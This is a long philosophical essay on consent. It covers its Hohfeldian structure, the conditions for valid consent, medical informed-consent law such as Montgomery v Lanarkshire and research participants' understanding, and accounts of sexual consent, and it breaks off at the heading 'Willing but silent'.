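# Consent in medicine, sex and business, and how a machine could reason with it

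## What is consent, and what does it change?

Consent is the permission one person gives another to do something that would otherwise wrong her. A man who walks into a stranger's house and sits down at her table is trespassing. If she has invited him to dinner, the same actions do her no wrong, because she has consented to them. Consent makes the same difference in surgery, sex, borrowing a car and using someone's personal data, which is why doctors, courts and businesses all deal with it.

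The word "consent" also covers the consent of the governed, which political philosophers discuss, and the "building consent" that a builder in some countries needs from a public authority. Medical and sexual ethics are concerned with a narrower kind, which releases people from duties. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls this permissive consent. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, compares it with building consent. An official who grants building consent has to check the plans against a list of criteria, and anyone else in the same post could do it instead. A householder deciding whom to let in doesn't have to apply any criteria. She can say yes because she likes the man, because she wants to impress someone, or for no particular reason, and nobody else can decide for her.

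### The parts of a consent transaction

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, person A consents to B's doing some act to A, under a certain description of that act. A is the consent-giver and B the consent-receiver, whichever of them raised the subject. The encyclopedia's example is a man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of an examination for cancer. His consent covers the touching only under that description. A physician who touched him in the same way for sexual pleasure would be doing something he never permitted, even if the two consultations looked identical on film.

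To say exactly what A's yes changes, most writers borrow the vocabulary of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. Lawyers of his day used the word "right" for several different things. Hohfeld, in the 1913 text excerpted as *Hohfeld on Rights*, thought that formal definitions of the basic legal relations were nearly useless, and he set the relations out in pairs instead, so that each position one party can hold has a matching position on the other side. Applied to the house, the pairs come out like this:

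| One party has | The other party has | In the case of the house |
|---|---|---|
| a right, or claim | a duty | A has a claim that B stay out, and B has a duty to A to stay out |
| a privilege, or liberty | no right | After the invitation B is at liberty to enter, and A has no claim that he stay out |
| a power | a liability | A can lift B's duty, and B's position is open to change at her word |
| an immunity | a disability | A passer-by, C, cannot lift B's duty to A, and A is safe from C's trying |

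Consent moves A and B from the first row to the second through the power in the third. *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019) quotes the philosopher Schnüriger's example of a car. The owner has a claim that another person not use her car, and he has a matching duty not to use it. She also has the power to waive her claim, and when she does, his duty ends. Philosophers call the ability to change rights and duties by an act intended to change them a normative power.

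On this analysis, B owed the duty to A, and it did not depend on A's coming to any harm. Someone who enters her house without permission while she is on holiday wrongs her even if he only reads a book in her armchair and leaves everything as he found it. When A consents, she keeps her right and, as Manson describes it, makes a limited exception to it. She still has her claim against C, and her claim that B keep out of her desk drawers.

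Accounts differ on how much B gets. In Hohfeld's scheme, a liberty is only the absence of a duty, so A does B no wrong if she doesn't come down and unlock the door. According to a summary in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, the political philosopher John Simmons wrote in 1976 that consent gives the other person a "special right" to act and puts a secondary obligation on the consenter not to interfere. The liberty account fits the dinner guest better. A can call the evening off at the door, which may be rude but doesn't violate any right of his to be in her house. When B does have a right against interference, as a tenant does, it is usually because A also promised him something.

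### Wanting, promising, asking and putting up with

Consent seems to be different from desire. A patient can dread an operation and still consent to it, and a lonely woman who would love some company has not consented to a neighbour climbing in through her window. Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, reviews a book by the legal scholar Peter Westen, who draws the line less sharply. He counts any of three states of mind as the core of consent: an unconditional desire for the act, a preference for it under the circumstances, or an indifference that makes the person willing to leave the matter to others. He does not think this core is enough by itself to make the act permissible.

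Promising is more closely related to consent, since it too is a normative power. Hurd (1996) writes in *The Moral Magic of Consent* that people who promise create obligations for themselves, while people who consent create rights for others. Simmons similarly held that the main purpose of a promise is to take on an obligation, and the main purpose of consent is to authorise what someone else does. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected in 1986 that people also consent to hold offices and to bear burdens, and that to consent to someone's government is to promise to obey. He concluded that promising is a special case of consenting. Raz is right about the English word, but his examples don't affect the distinction between promising and permissive consent, such as when a host says "come in" without promising anything.

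Raz also gives the example of a park with a notice at the gate saying that anyone who enters must keep certain rules. A walker reads it and goes in because he wants a pleasant afternoon, not because he wants to take on obligations. Raz thinks the walker still consents to the rules, because the walker believes that entering will bind him to them and that onlookers will see it that way. If Raz is right, A can exercise a normative power without aiming to change rights and duties, though she must know that she is changing them.

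A request does more than consent does. If A asks B to come in and feed the cat while she is away, she lifts his duty to stay out and also gives him a reason to go in. If she merely tells him he may use the garden, she only lifts the duty, and she has no cause to complain if he never comes. So a request for something within A's control normally includes her consent, but she can consent without requesting anything. People can also ask for things they have no power to permit, as when A asks B to fetch her ball from somebody else's garden.

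Putting up with something is different from consenting to it. If a woman watches strangers cut across her lawn every morning and keeps quiet because she is afraid of an argument, they are still trespassing. Likewise, in a far more serious case, a person who submits to an attacker because the alternative is worse has not consented to the attack.

### Valid consent, invalid consent and no consent

Consent is valid when it makes the act permissible. The usual account sets three conditions for valid consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "informed consent" is shorthand for all three.

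The consent-giver must be *informed*, meaning that she understands what she is permitting. How much she must understand is disputed. Medical ethics typically requires the doctor to disclose everything relevant and the patient to understand it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a much lower bar. On this view, she need only understand that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what the other person is asking her to permit. For the last of these, she and the consent-receiver must share an understanding of how her consent will move the boundary between them.

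Consent must be *voluntary*, meaning free of pressures that would invalidate it. The standard example is coercion. On the definition most philosophers accept, a man coerces a woman, roughly, if he threatens that refusing will cost her dearly, compared with either her present position or the one she is entitled to.

The person giving consent also needs *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and express a choice about a particular matter. Capacity varies from one decision to another. Manson describes a person with dementia who might well be able to decide whether to let a neighbour into her house, but not to decide about major surgery or large sums of money.

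The three conditions assume that A has the power to give the permission. Manson imagines two joint owners, either of whom may sell the thing they own. One of them, A, gives a friend permission to use it, unaware that the other has already sold it. A is informed about the act, free and competent, but her permission has no effect because the thing is no longer hers to lend. Some writers add that nobody has the power to give certain permissions. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, points out that most legal systems do not enforce agreements to commit crimes, to become a slave or to let someone kill you. He suggests that this may be because the rights are inalienable, or because the idea of creating a moral obligation to do something immoral may be contradictory.

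Consent can therefore fail in two ways. A may never have given it, or she may have given it under conditions that stop it from working. People in medicine call the second "invalid consent", while contract lawyers would often call it a lack of consent. The choice of words can have consequences. In Texas in 1992 a man broke into a woman's apartment at night with a knife and told her he was going to have sex with her. She said she would submit if he wore a condom. A grand jury declined to indict him for rape, and one participant said afterwards that several members had thought the bargain amounted to consent. According to Hurd, Westen thinks the jurors confused *factual* consent, her choice of the less terrible option, with *legal* consent, which also requires adequate freedom. Hurd would go further and not call her choice consent at all, on the view that a woman who acquiesces at knifepoint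 gives her attacker no permission.

Manson points out that we can say a fake diamond is not a diamond, but we can also call a forged theatre ticket a sort of ticket, since it is forged for a particular show, even though it won't get anyone in. Similarly, whether we describe defective consent as "not consent" or "invalid consent", we reach the right verdict on the Texas case, provided that we ask how an apparent yes came about. Distinguishing the two failures still matters in practice because if A never consented, B has to ask her, but if she consented under a threat or a misunderstanding, asking again is useless until somebody removes the threat or clears up the mistake.

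Sometimes B reasonably believes that A has consented when A hasn't. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an American case of 1891, a woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants and held out her arm without realising that the doctor was about to vaccinate her. Hurd holds that the doctor violated her rights but had an excellent excuse. Many lawyers would say instead that he was justified. Hurd's view has the advantage of separating whether A consented from whether B deserves blame.

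### Scope and revocation

The scope of a consent is what it permits, who may do it, for what purpose and for how long. If A lets B into her house, that does not permit C to enter or B to kiss her.

Manson points out that consent covers types of act, not single events. If A lends B her camera, B can collect it whatever tie he is wearing, and A doesn't know which pictures he will take. Every consent leaves many details open but still has limits. Similarly, many different sets of apples would fill an order for five red ones, but none would include a green apple. A person who gives blood to a biobank, a store of samples for future research, can permit studies that nobody has yet designed without permitting the bank to sell her data or pass it to the police.

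A's intentions can't fully determine what her consent covers. Suppose a clinician takes A's blood with a syringe made in Scotland. A knows nothing about where the syringe came from, so she can't have intended to permit the use of a Scottish one, yet the clinician does her no wrong. A would have agreed had she known, but Manson rejects that as the test of what consent covers. In a second case, A has casual sex with B, who mistakes it for the start of a relationship and pesters her for weeks. She would have refused had she known this would happen, but her consent was still valid.

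His own answer, which builds on Hurd's work, starts from the rules that make consent necessary. Puncturing a person's skin needs her permission and using Scottish goods does not, so A has to understand and intend the puncture but need not know that the syringe is Scottish. These rules can change, however. If A has a horror of Scottish objects and tells the clinician so, he may not use the syringe. If she could easily mention her horror but keeps quiet, he wrongs her blamelessly if consent is a state of mind, and does not wrong her if consent has to be communicated.

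People can also revoke, or withdraw, their consent, after which the act is no longer permissible. When a host tells her guest to leave, his duty to stay out of her house returns once he has had a reasonable time to go. Revocation isn't always possible. A patient can generally stop an invasive procedure that she agreed to, but someone who has signed a contract to sell her car cannot take the sale back.

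### Express, tacit, presumed, hypothetical and proxy consent

*Express consent* is actual consent given in words or writing, such as a signature on a hospital form. *Tacit consent* is also actual consent, but A gives it through conduct or silence that a convention treats as consent. For example, a patient who knows what a nurse's needle is for tacitly consents by holding out her arm. Her case differs from that of the woman watching strangers cross her lawn, because no convention treats that woman's silence as consent.

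*Hypothetical consent* is what a person would agree to if asked under stated conditions. An unconscious man would very probably agree to an operation that will save his life, but he has not done so. Surgeons who operate are relying on a prediction about him.

*Presumed consent* is a policy or judgement that treats a person as permitting an act unless there is evidence of refusal. Under an opt-out system of organ donation, for example, surgeons may take organs from dead people who recorded no objection while alive. Critics call this consent a fiction, and they are right if the policy assumes that everyone who failed to object tacitly agreed, because no convention gives silence that meaning. The policy makes more sense if it rests on the guess that most people would have agreed, but then its supporters have to explain why hypothetical consent should count when nobody actually gave it. They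 could also drop the language of consent and argue, as the encyclopedia suggests, that the benefit to the recipient is huge and the harm to the dead far smaller.

*Proxy consent* is consent that one person gives on behalf of another who cannot decide, as parents do when a small child needs treatment. Parents have this power only over their own children. It also ends eventually, and Manson asks whether it should pass to the child all at once or whether parents and adolescents should share it for a time.

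### "Moral magic" and its limits

Hurd calls this "moral magic". She observes that people can release others from obligations with a nod. It resembles magic because the nod changes nothing else about the act. A football tackle, which players consent to, hurts about as much as an assault. Philosophers disagree about where consent gets this power, but few doubt that the power exists.

They disagree about what the force is. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, distinguishes eight accounts. On two of them, consent restricts the person who gives it. She loses the opportunity to complain later, but what the other person does to her may still be a serious wrong. On the other six, consent is a permission that frees the person who receives it from an obligation. The dinner guest fits the second group because he did not trespass, so his host had no complaint to forfeit.

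Even on the more generous accounts, consent has limited effects. In 2005 Hurd wrote that consent can turn a wrong into a right, but the 2024 essay says it may not be enough to make an action moral. The more cautious claim is easier to defend. If A invites B to play the drums in her living room at two in the morning, B does A no wrong, but the family next door can complain just as much as before, because A's permission released B only from a duty to A.

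Consent cancels only some of the duties owed to the person who gives it. If a woman lets a plumber open up her bathroom wall, he doesn't wrong her by making a hole in it, but he still has a duty to do the work competently.

Consent removes one reason against an act. It doesn't give the person who receives it a reason to act, and all the other reasons for and against the act still count. For example, a customer can consent to a haircut that will make her miserable for a month. If the barber foresees this and says nothing, he does not wrong her by cutting her hair, though warning her would have been kinder.

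## What makes a patient's consent valid?

### From the doctor's judgement to the patient's permission

For most of the history of medicine, doctors did not think they needed a patient's permission. The Hippocratic writings, the best-known medical texts of ancient Greece, advised them to conceal most things from the patient during treatment. When doctors did ask for consent, they were often protecting themselves. O'Shea's *Historical Perspectives in Medical Ethics* describes how the physicians of the gravely ill Byzantine emperor Justin II asked him to hand them the scalpel so that nobody could blame them if he died.

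In 1914 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*, that any mentally competent adult has the right to decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that operating on a patient without consent is an assault. This let patients refuse an operation but did not oblige doctors to tell them much about it, so a patient's consent was valid even if they knew nothing of the risks.

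Abuses in medical research gave further reasons to ask for consent. After the Second World War, judges at Nuremberg tried German doctors who had infected prisoners' wounds with gangrene and held prisoners in tanks of ice water. In 1947 the judges drew up the Nuremberg Code, which first requires that people take part in research voluntarily and with understanding. Most ordinary doctors thought the code was meant for barbarians and had little to do with their own work. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki of 1964 was looser and called for consent only "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". Meanwhile, in the Tuskegee syphilis study, American researchers were withholding treatment from hundreds of infected black men who believed that taking part was good for their health. More than a hundred people had died of complications by the time publicity ended the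 study in 1972.

The phrase "informed consent" first appeared in a Californian case of 1957, *Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University Board of Trustees*. The judgment required doctors to disclose enough for the patient's consent to be "intelligent", but also to put her welfare first, which could mean saying less if a full account would frighten her. Over the 1970s American writers increasingly resolved this conflict in favour of disclosure, because they came to see the patient's autonomy, her ability to run her own life, as the main reason for seeking her consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this change to the philosophers Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, among others, and to the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report of 1979.

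### What a doctor has to tell

A doctor can't tell a patient everything, so courts have used three standards to decide which facts the doctor must disclose. Under the *professional standard*, the doctor must disclose whatever doctors in the field customarily do. Under the *reasonable person standard*, the doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. Under the *individual standard*, the doctor must disclose whatever this particular patient would find relevant given the patient's own values, however unusual.

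The choice between them decided the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, gave birth in a Scottish hospital in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies with broad shoulders, which sometimes stick after the head has come out, a problem called shoulder dystocia. Both sides agreed that a diabetic mother's risk of it was 9 to 10%. Staff can usually free the baby, in about 70% of cases by forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. When shoulder dystocia occurred with a diabetic mother, the risk of damage to the nerves of the baby's arm was about 0.2%, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord was below 0.1%. After shoulder dystocia, 11% of women have a haemorrhage and 3.8% suffer the most severe kind of tear.

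Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was larger than usual but did not mention shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan testified that she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically. She did not raise it herself because the chance of serious harm to the baby was small, and because any diabetic woman who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in mothers' interests. During the birth the baby's shoulder stuck. McLellan took twelve minutes to deliver him, and lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy, which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

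The Scottish courts applied the professional standard in the form of the *Bolam* test, named after an English case of 1957. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. The experts disagreed about McLellan's silence, but she needed only one respectable group of colleagues on her side, so Montgomery lost.

Two exceptions might have saved Montgomery's case. Judges could insist on a warning where there was a substantial risk of grave consequences, but the Scottish courts considered the tiny risk of lasting injury to the baby instead of the 9 to 10% risk of the emergency. A doctor also had to answer a patient's questions, but the courts decided that Montgomery had expressed worries without asking about specific risks. The Supreme Court thought the distinction between worries and questions was perverse, because the less a patient knows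 about what could go wrong, the less able she is to ask about it and the more she needs to be told.

Under the reasonable person standard, McLellan had to explain the risk and discuss a caesarean. A one-in-ten chance of a frightening emergency would matter to most people, especially when the alternative carried an extremely small risk for the mother and almost none for the baby. McLellan kept quiet because she thought nearly every diabetic woman who knew about shoulder dystocia would choose a caesarean. If she was right, reasonable patients find the risk significant, so her reason for not mentioning it counted against her.

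The individual standard gives the same answer, because McLellan had written in her notes that Montgomery was worried about the baby's size. This standard makes a difference when a patient cares about something that most people in her position would not. For example, an amateur singer might rather live with a harmless lump in her neck than accept a slight risk of hoarseness. In *Rogers v Whitaker*, a 1992 Australian case, a woman already blind in one eye had anxiously asked about the risks of treatment that could blind the other.

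The Supreme Court followed *Rogers* and combined the two standards. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk. The second part of the test is narrower than the pure individual standard, because doctors don't have to guess at concerns that a patient has kept to herself.

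The court added that no percentage marks the point at which a risk becomes material, and that a doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by overwhelming the patient with technical detail or collecting a signature. It also considered the objections that consultations are short, that some patients would rather trust their doctors, and that the new test would make lawsuits harder to predict. The judges accepted the last objection, but thought that protecting patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid justified some unpredictability.

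*Montgomery* also requires doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend. The court didn't explain who decides which alternatives are reasonable, and the UK Supreme Court addressed that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A 39-year-old man went into hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist did not suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and she had no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs and that he would have taken them. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision, and the court held that she therefore did not have to mention them.

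So the professional standard now determines which treatments a doctor must discuss, and *Montgomery* determines what she must tell the patient about each. The judges imagined a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor, with respectable professional support, considers four reasonable. She must discuss those four, and also no treatment if that is reasonable, but need not mention the other six. *Montgomery* would still be decided the same way, because McLellan admitted that she would have performed a caesarean on request.

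The court rejected the family's argument mainly because it would extend the duty to inform beyond *Montgomery* without good reason. The judges held that narrowing the possible treatments down to the reasonable ones is a matter of clinical judgement. They also worried that requiring doctors to describe treatments they think inappropriate would put them in an awkward position and give patients too much information. The court's reasoning seems right for treatments that don't work. It is less convincing when doctors rule out a treatment because they think a small chance of benefit isn't worth the side effects, since *Montgomery* took that kind of judgement away from them. A patient who never hears of the treatment can't disagree with the doctor's decision or ask another doctor about it.

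### Who is able to decide

Information helps a patient only if they can use it to decide. Clinicians assessing decision-making capacity usually look for four abilities. Suppose a surgeon recommends amputation to a man with a gangrenous foot.

The patient has to *understand* what the surgeon has told him, which she can check by asking him to explain it in his own words. He has to *appreciate* that it applies to him. A man who can repeat the surgeon's figures but insists that his own foot is only dirty lacks this ability. He has to be able to *reason*, which means comparing the options by what he cares about. He also has to *express a choice* and keep to it long enough for others to act on it. None of these abilities requires him to agree with the surgeon. If he grasps that he will probably die without the operation, and says that he is old and would rather die with both feet, he has capacity.

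People have these abilities to different degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in 1989 that the required level should depend on the decision. An assessor can err by letting an incapable person harm himself or by overriding a capable one. The first mistake gets worse as the danger increases, so on this view a patient should need more capacity to make a dangerous choice than a safe one.

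With a sliding threshold, the man with gangrene might have enough capacity to accept the amputation but not enough to refuse it, because refusing is much more dangerous. But he is considering the same facts and options either way, so it is hard to see why he would understand them well enough to say yes but not well enough to say no. Critics suggest that risk should affect how carefully we check for capacity, not how much of it we require. A surgeon can reasonably spend an hour with a man refusing an amputation and a minute with one refusing a sticking plaster, while looking for the same abilities in both. Defenders can fairly reply that the line has to go somewhere and that the stakes are a sensible way to set it, but this doesn't explain how the same understanding could be enough for one answer and not the other.

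Doctors must sometimes respect a patient's refusal even when it is badly informed. Suppose a man refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and there is no time to correct it. Doctors still may not strap him down and operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a refusal of an intrusion into the body often counts even when the patient couldn't have given valid consent to it.

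Some disability rights advocates object to all capacity tests, citing Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. According to O'Shea, some of them would ask only whether someone who knows the person well can reasonably see a will or intention in what she does. This would protect people whom doctors dismiss too quickly, but it might also leave a confused patient to bear the results of a choice she didn't understand. O'Shea thinks we don't yet know which effect would be larger. Under current rules, if a patient lacks capacity, doctors turn to any instructions she wrote in advance or to a proxy.

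### What research participants understand

Most studies of patients' understanding concern clinical trials. The best pooled figures come from *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015), which searched the literature up to October 2013 and combined 103 studies of 135 groups, mostly adult patients but also parents who had enrolled their children. *PLOS ONE* later published an updated meta-analysis but retracted it (*Retraction*, 2025), so it is not a reliable source.

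| What the participant had to understand | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| She could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The possible risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| The use of a placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation, the use of chance to assign treatments | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% could name even one risk. Tam and colleagues found no improvement over thirty years.

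These averages combine very different studies, which ranged from 8 people to 1,789 and asked different questions at different times. One team tested parents within an hour of the consent discussion, while another questioned participants roughly five years after their trial. Someone who can't explain randomisation after five years may have understood it when she signed.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that used published questionnaires to test what participants knew, not how well informed they felt. Understanding of randomisation ranged from 10% in an Argentine study to 96% in one subgroup of an American one. The Argentine patients were also overconfident, since 51.4% rated their knowledge of the study as high but only 14.3% scored high when tested. In an Italian study, participants could consult the consent form while they answered,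 and in one group everyone identified the risks, so some of the failures in other studies are probably failures of memory. But many people in the Italian study couldn't find the answers even with the form in front of them.

People who join a randomised trial often believe that it works like ordinary treatment, a mistake called the *therapeutic misconception*. A doctor treating a patient normally chooses the drug she thinks will suit him best. In a randomised trial, chance decides which drug he gets, it may be a placebo, and the purpose is to learn something that will help future patients. Participants who don't understand this expect too much benefit and worry too little about the risks.

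A patient can make this mistake even if he knows he is taking part in research. In a study of 50 American cancer patients, everyone knew that, but only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks. Tam and colleagues report that 62.4% of participants had no therapeutic misconception, but they define the misconception as being unaware that success is uncertain. A patient can know that a drug might fail and still think his doctor picked it for him, so their figure doesn't measure how common this mistake is.

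### Understanding, or a fair chance to understand?

In their 1986 book, Faden and Beauchamp think a patient's consent is valid only if she authorises the treatment autonomously, which requires her to understand its nature, purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives. She need not have learned these things from her doctor, since a surgeon having her own gallbladder removed may already know them all. If about half the people in a trial don't understand that chance decides their treatment, those people's consent is not valid in Faden and Beauchamp's view.

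Dougherty explains in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* why this answer is uncomfortable. If patients must understand everything that doctors have to disclose, then malpractice is widespread. And if no practical reform could make them understand it, insisting on the requirement would end a lot of valuable treatment and research. These consequences are good reasons to hope that Faden and Beauchamp are wrong, but don't show that they are, because much of the consent that hospitals collect may be defective.

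Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2003 for a weaker requirement. A participant has to know what it means to consent and have a basic idea of what will happen to her, for example that she will get injections. Researchers must take reasonable steps to explain the rest, but they need not do "whatever it takes to ensure comprehension". Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich require similarly little understanding. They are more concerned with fraud, and they argue that a researcher who describes the risks honestly and plainly has not defrauded a participant who doesn't understand them. David Wendler similarly argues that researchers must tell participants about randomisation, but that participants don't have to understand it.

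These writers are right about some cases. If a doctor gives a patient a simple explanation that she could easily follow, and she doesn't bother to listen, he doesn't seem to wrong her by going ahead. But many of the people in the surveys are ill, and the forms are often long. In a Canadian study, 18% of participants admitted they hadn't read all of the information letter, and 10% said they had been afraid to ask questions. Handing a frightened person a long form does not give her a fair chance to understand it.

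Suppose a researcher gives an excellent explanation that everyone else follows, but she notices that one participant still thinks the trial carries no risk. It seems clear that she should try again. A defender of the fair-opportunity view can accept this, since an opportunity is hardly fair if the researcher sees that the participant has misunderstood and says nothing. The two sides would then disagree only about mistakes that nobody notices or that nobody can correct with reasonable effort.

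Dougherty's own position takes something from each side. He imagines officials who dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who gets hurt taking a short cut through the site. Whether the officials can say that it was his own choice depends on what they did beforehand, such as putting up warnings. Similarly, a doctor has a duty to put her patient in a good position to decide, and if he agreed because she failed to do so, she can't appeal to his agreement. In Dougherty's example, a surgeon doesn't tell a man that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The man is unwilling to become sterile but signs the form, and his consent is invalid.

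This account also separates negligence from invalid consent, which are easy to confuse. In *Montgomery* the claim was that McLellan had been negligent, and Lady Hale, one of the judges, quoted a textbook's remark that such cases don't depend on whether the patient had enough information to consent at all. On Dougherty's view, Montgomery could have gone further and said that her agreement to a vaginal birth was invalid, because the court found that she would probably have chosen a caesarean if McLellan had told her about the risk. If she would have chosen a vaginal birth anyway, McLellan would still have been negligent, but the agreement would have been valid.

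Dougherty thinks that consent can fail despite the doctor's efforts, if the patient is in a poor position to decide for reasons the doctor can do nothing about. But he also doubts that a person must grasp even the basic nature of what she permits, because people seem able to consent to surprises.

The dispute is easier to settle for some trials than for others. If a trial compares two standard drugs that work about equally well, a participant who doesn't understand randomisation loses very little, and a fair explanation seems sufficient. If it tests a dangerous new operation, a participant who believes her surgeon chose it for her benefit may be risking her life because of a mistake, so the researcher should confirm that she understands before enrolling her.

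### Going ahead without full consent

In an emergency, a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without asking, unless she knows of a refusal. Emergency research is harder to justify, because a trial may not serve the interests of the person in it. But there is often no time to ask the patient or his family, and emergency medicine could not improve without trials. Many doctors therefore accept an exception to the need for consent, with substitutes such as telling the patient afterwards what they did.

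Patients can also waive some of the requirements. The UK Supreme Court said in *Montgomery* that a doctor need not discuss risks with someone who makes clear that she would rather not hear about them. O'Shea reports the complaint that medicine has slipped into a "mandatory autonomism", which forces decisions on people who would rather leave them to someone else. A waiver is easiest to accept if the patient can take it back, as when she says "you decide, unless I ask". Bioethicists are more suspicious of a blanket permission to do whatever the doctor thinks best, and some rights may not be waivable at all. For instance, a person probably can't sign away her right to leave a clinical trial.

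Under the *therapeutic exception*, a doctor may withhold information if she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. McLellan could not rely on this exception, because she kept quiet to prevent her patients from making a choice she disagreed with, and the court said the exception is not meant to stop people from making informed choices. The nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom helps cause it, is a better reason for the exception. Most philosophers who have written about the effect support withholding some information when it would be severe and unavoidable, though lying to the patient is still wrong.

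The largest exception is for low-risk research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, US federal rules let review boards, the committees that approve studies, waive informed consent requirements for many studies that involve no more than minimal risk, and regulators widened this provision in 2018. Since then, participants can also authorise the use of their donated blood in any future trial, without giving specific consent to each one. In a study of anonymised health records, the main danger is a data breach. Few patients can judge how likely that is, so good security protects them better than a consent form would.

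### A sliding scale

These exceptions are easier to understand if informed consent is several requirements, some of which can be dropped more easily than others. A nurse taking a routine blood sample doesn't have to explain the remote risks of a clean needle, even to a patient who knows nothing about them. But she can't hold him down if he refuses, or lie to him about what the blood is for. Before major surgery, he is also entitled to a careful explanation, time to think, a check that he has understood, and usually a written record.

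How much of the bundle a patient is owed depends mainly on how risky and invasive the treatment is and how much it will affect her life. She is owed more when the decision depends on disputed values, when the treatment involves a private part of the body, or when the practitioner is unsupervised or has a conflict of interest. A testicular examination is as safe as a look at a mole on someone's cheek, but it needs much clearer permission.

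Current practice doesn't follow this scale closely. Researchers face stricter consent rules than clinicians who do equally intrusive things to their patients, usually on the grounds that research aims at knowledge and treatment aims at the patient's good. But a committee has already checked the trial for safety, while a surgeon who earns more by operating more may have nobody checking his advice. On a scale set by risk and supervision, some surgical patients should get more protection than they do now, and people in some very safe trials could manage with less.

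Someone has to decide where each case falls on the scale. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, has proposed an "intervention ladder" that sorts interventions in advance into broad categories by how intrusive they are. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer suggested that a crude rule applying to everyone might serve most practical purposes, because we often can't tell beforehand which cases need full consent. Either would be safer than leaving the decision to each doctor, since McLellan had adjusted what she said to her own estimate of the risk and thought it too small to mention.

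## What counts as consenting to sex?

A surgeon can check a consent form to see whether a patient has agreed to an operation. People rarely sign a form before sex, and often they haven't said much either. Sexual ethicists therefore have to ask whether consenting is something a person thinks, something she says, or both, which medical ethicists can usually avoid asking.

### Three accounts

On the *mental account*, consent is a state of mind, and whatever a person says or does is only evidence of it. Its defenders disagree about which state of mind. Hurd thinks a woman consents to sex by intending that it happen. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander thinks she consents by deciding to give up any complaint about it. Ferzan (2016), in *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape*, thinks she only has to make an inner choice to allow it, the thought "this is okay with me".

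On the *communicative account*, a person consents through words or conduct that convey permission, whatever she privately thinks. Someone who says "I promise" with his fingers crossed has still promised, and on this account consent works the same way. The *hybrid account* requires both the choice to give permission and its expression. Dougherty's 2015 article "Yes Means Yes" is a well-known argument that consent requires communication, but Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, classes it as a hybrid account because Dougherty also thinks that nobody consents without intending to.

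The argument for the mental account starts from autonomy. Ferzan argues that if a woman's rights over her body exist to give her control of it, we respect that control best by letting her release other people from their duties simply by choosing to. She compares this with abandoning property. If an owner decides to give up her old bicycle, it stops being hers, and a man who rides off on it hasn't stolen it, even if he thinks he has.

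In *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (2019), Dougherty replies with the example of Harriet, who leaves her scarf at a party, decides it isn't worth fetching, then changes her mind and messages the host to ask for it. The scarf still seems to be hers, but it wouldn't be if her earlier decision had been enough to abandon it. This is a good reply to the analogy with abandonment, but a weaker objection to the mental account of consent, because abandonment is final, while a person who has silently decided to allow something can silently change her mind.

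The argument for communication starts from the other person's position. Bolinger imagines that Arnold asks Beth to perform an operation that would improve his life but isn't strictly necessary. If his consent depends on his state of mind, then even if he signs a form and swears that he means it, Beth still runs some risk of seriously wronging him. She might reasonably refuse, and then Arnold can't get the operation. Defenders of the mental account can say that nobody would blame Beth for an honest mistake. Bolinger replies that a conscientious person wants to avoid wronging people, not just to have an excuse when she does.

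Dougherty originally argued, as Smith (2024) explains in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, that if someone ignores a person's wishes, she must be able to confront him and expect him to make up for it. That requires both of them to believe that she didn't consent, and each to believe that the other believes it. People don't usually come to hold these beliefs without communicating.

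Communication may also matter when nobody makes a mistake. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, describes a wife, Mary, who can put up a physical barrier against her husband just by willing it. She has complete control over whether they have sex, but her husband checks only whether the barrier is there and pays no attention to whether she consents. Healey thinks their marriage lacks something important, a shared understanding that each is guided by what the other permits.

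### Willing but silent

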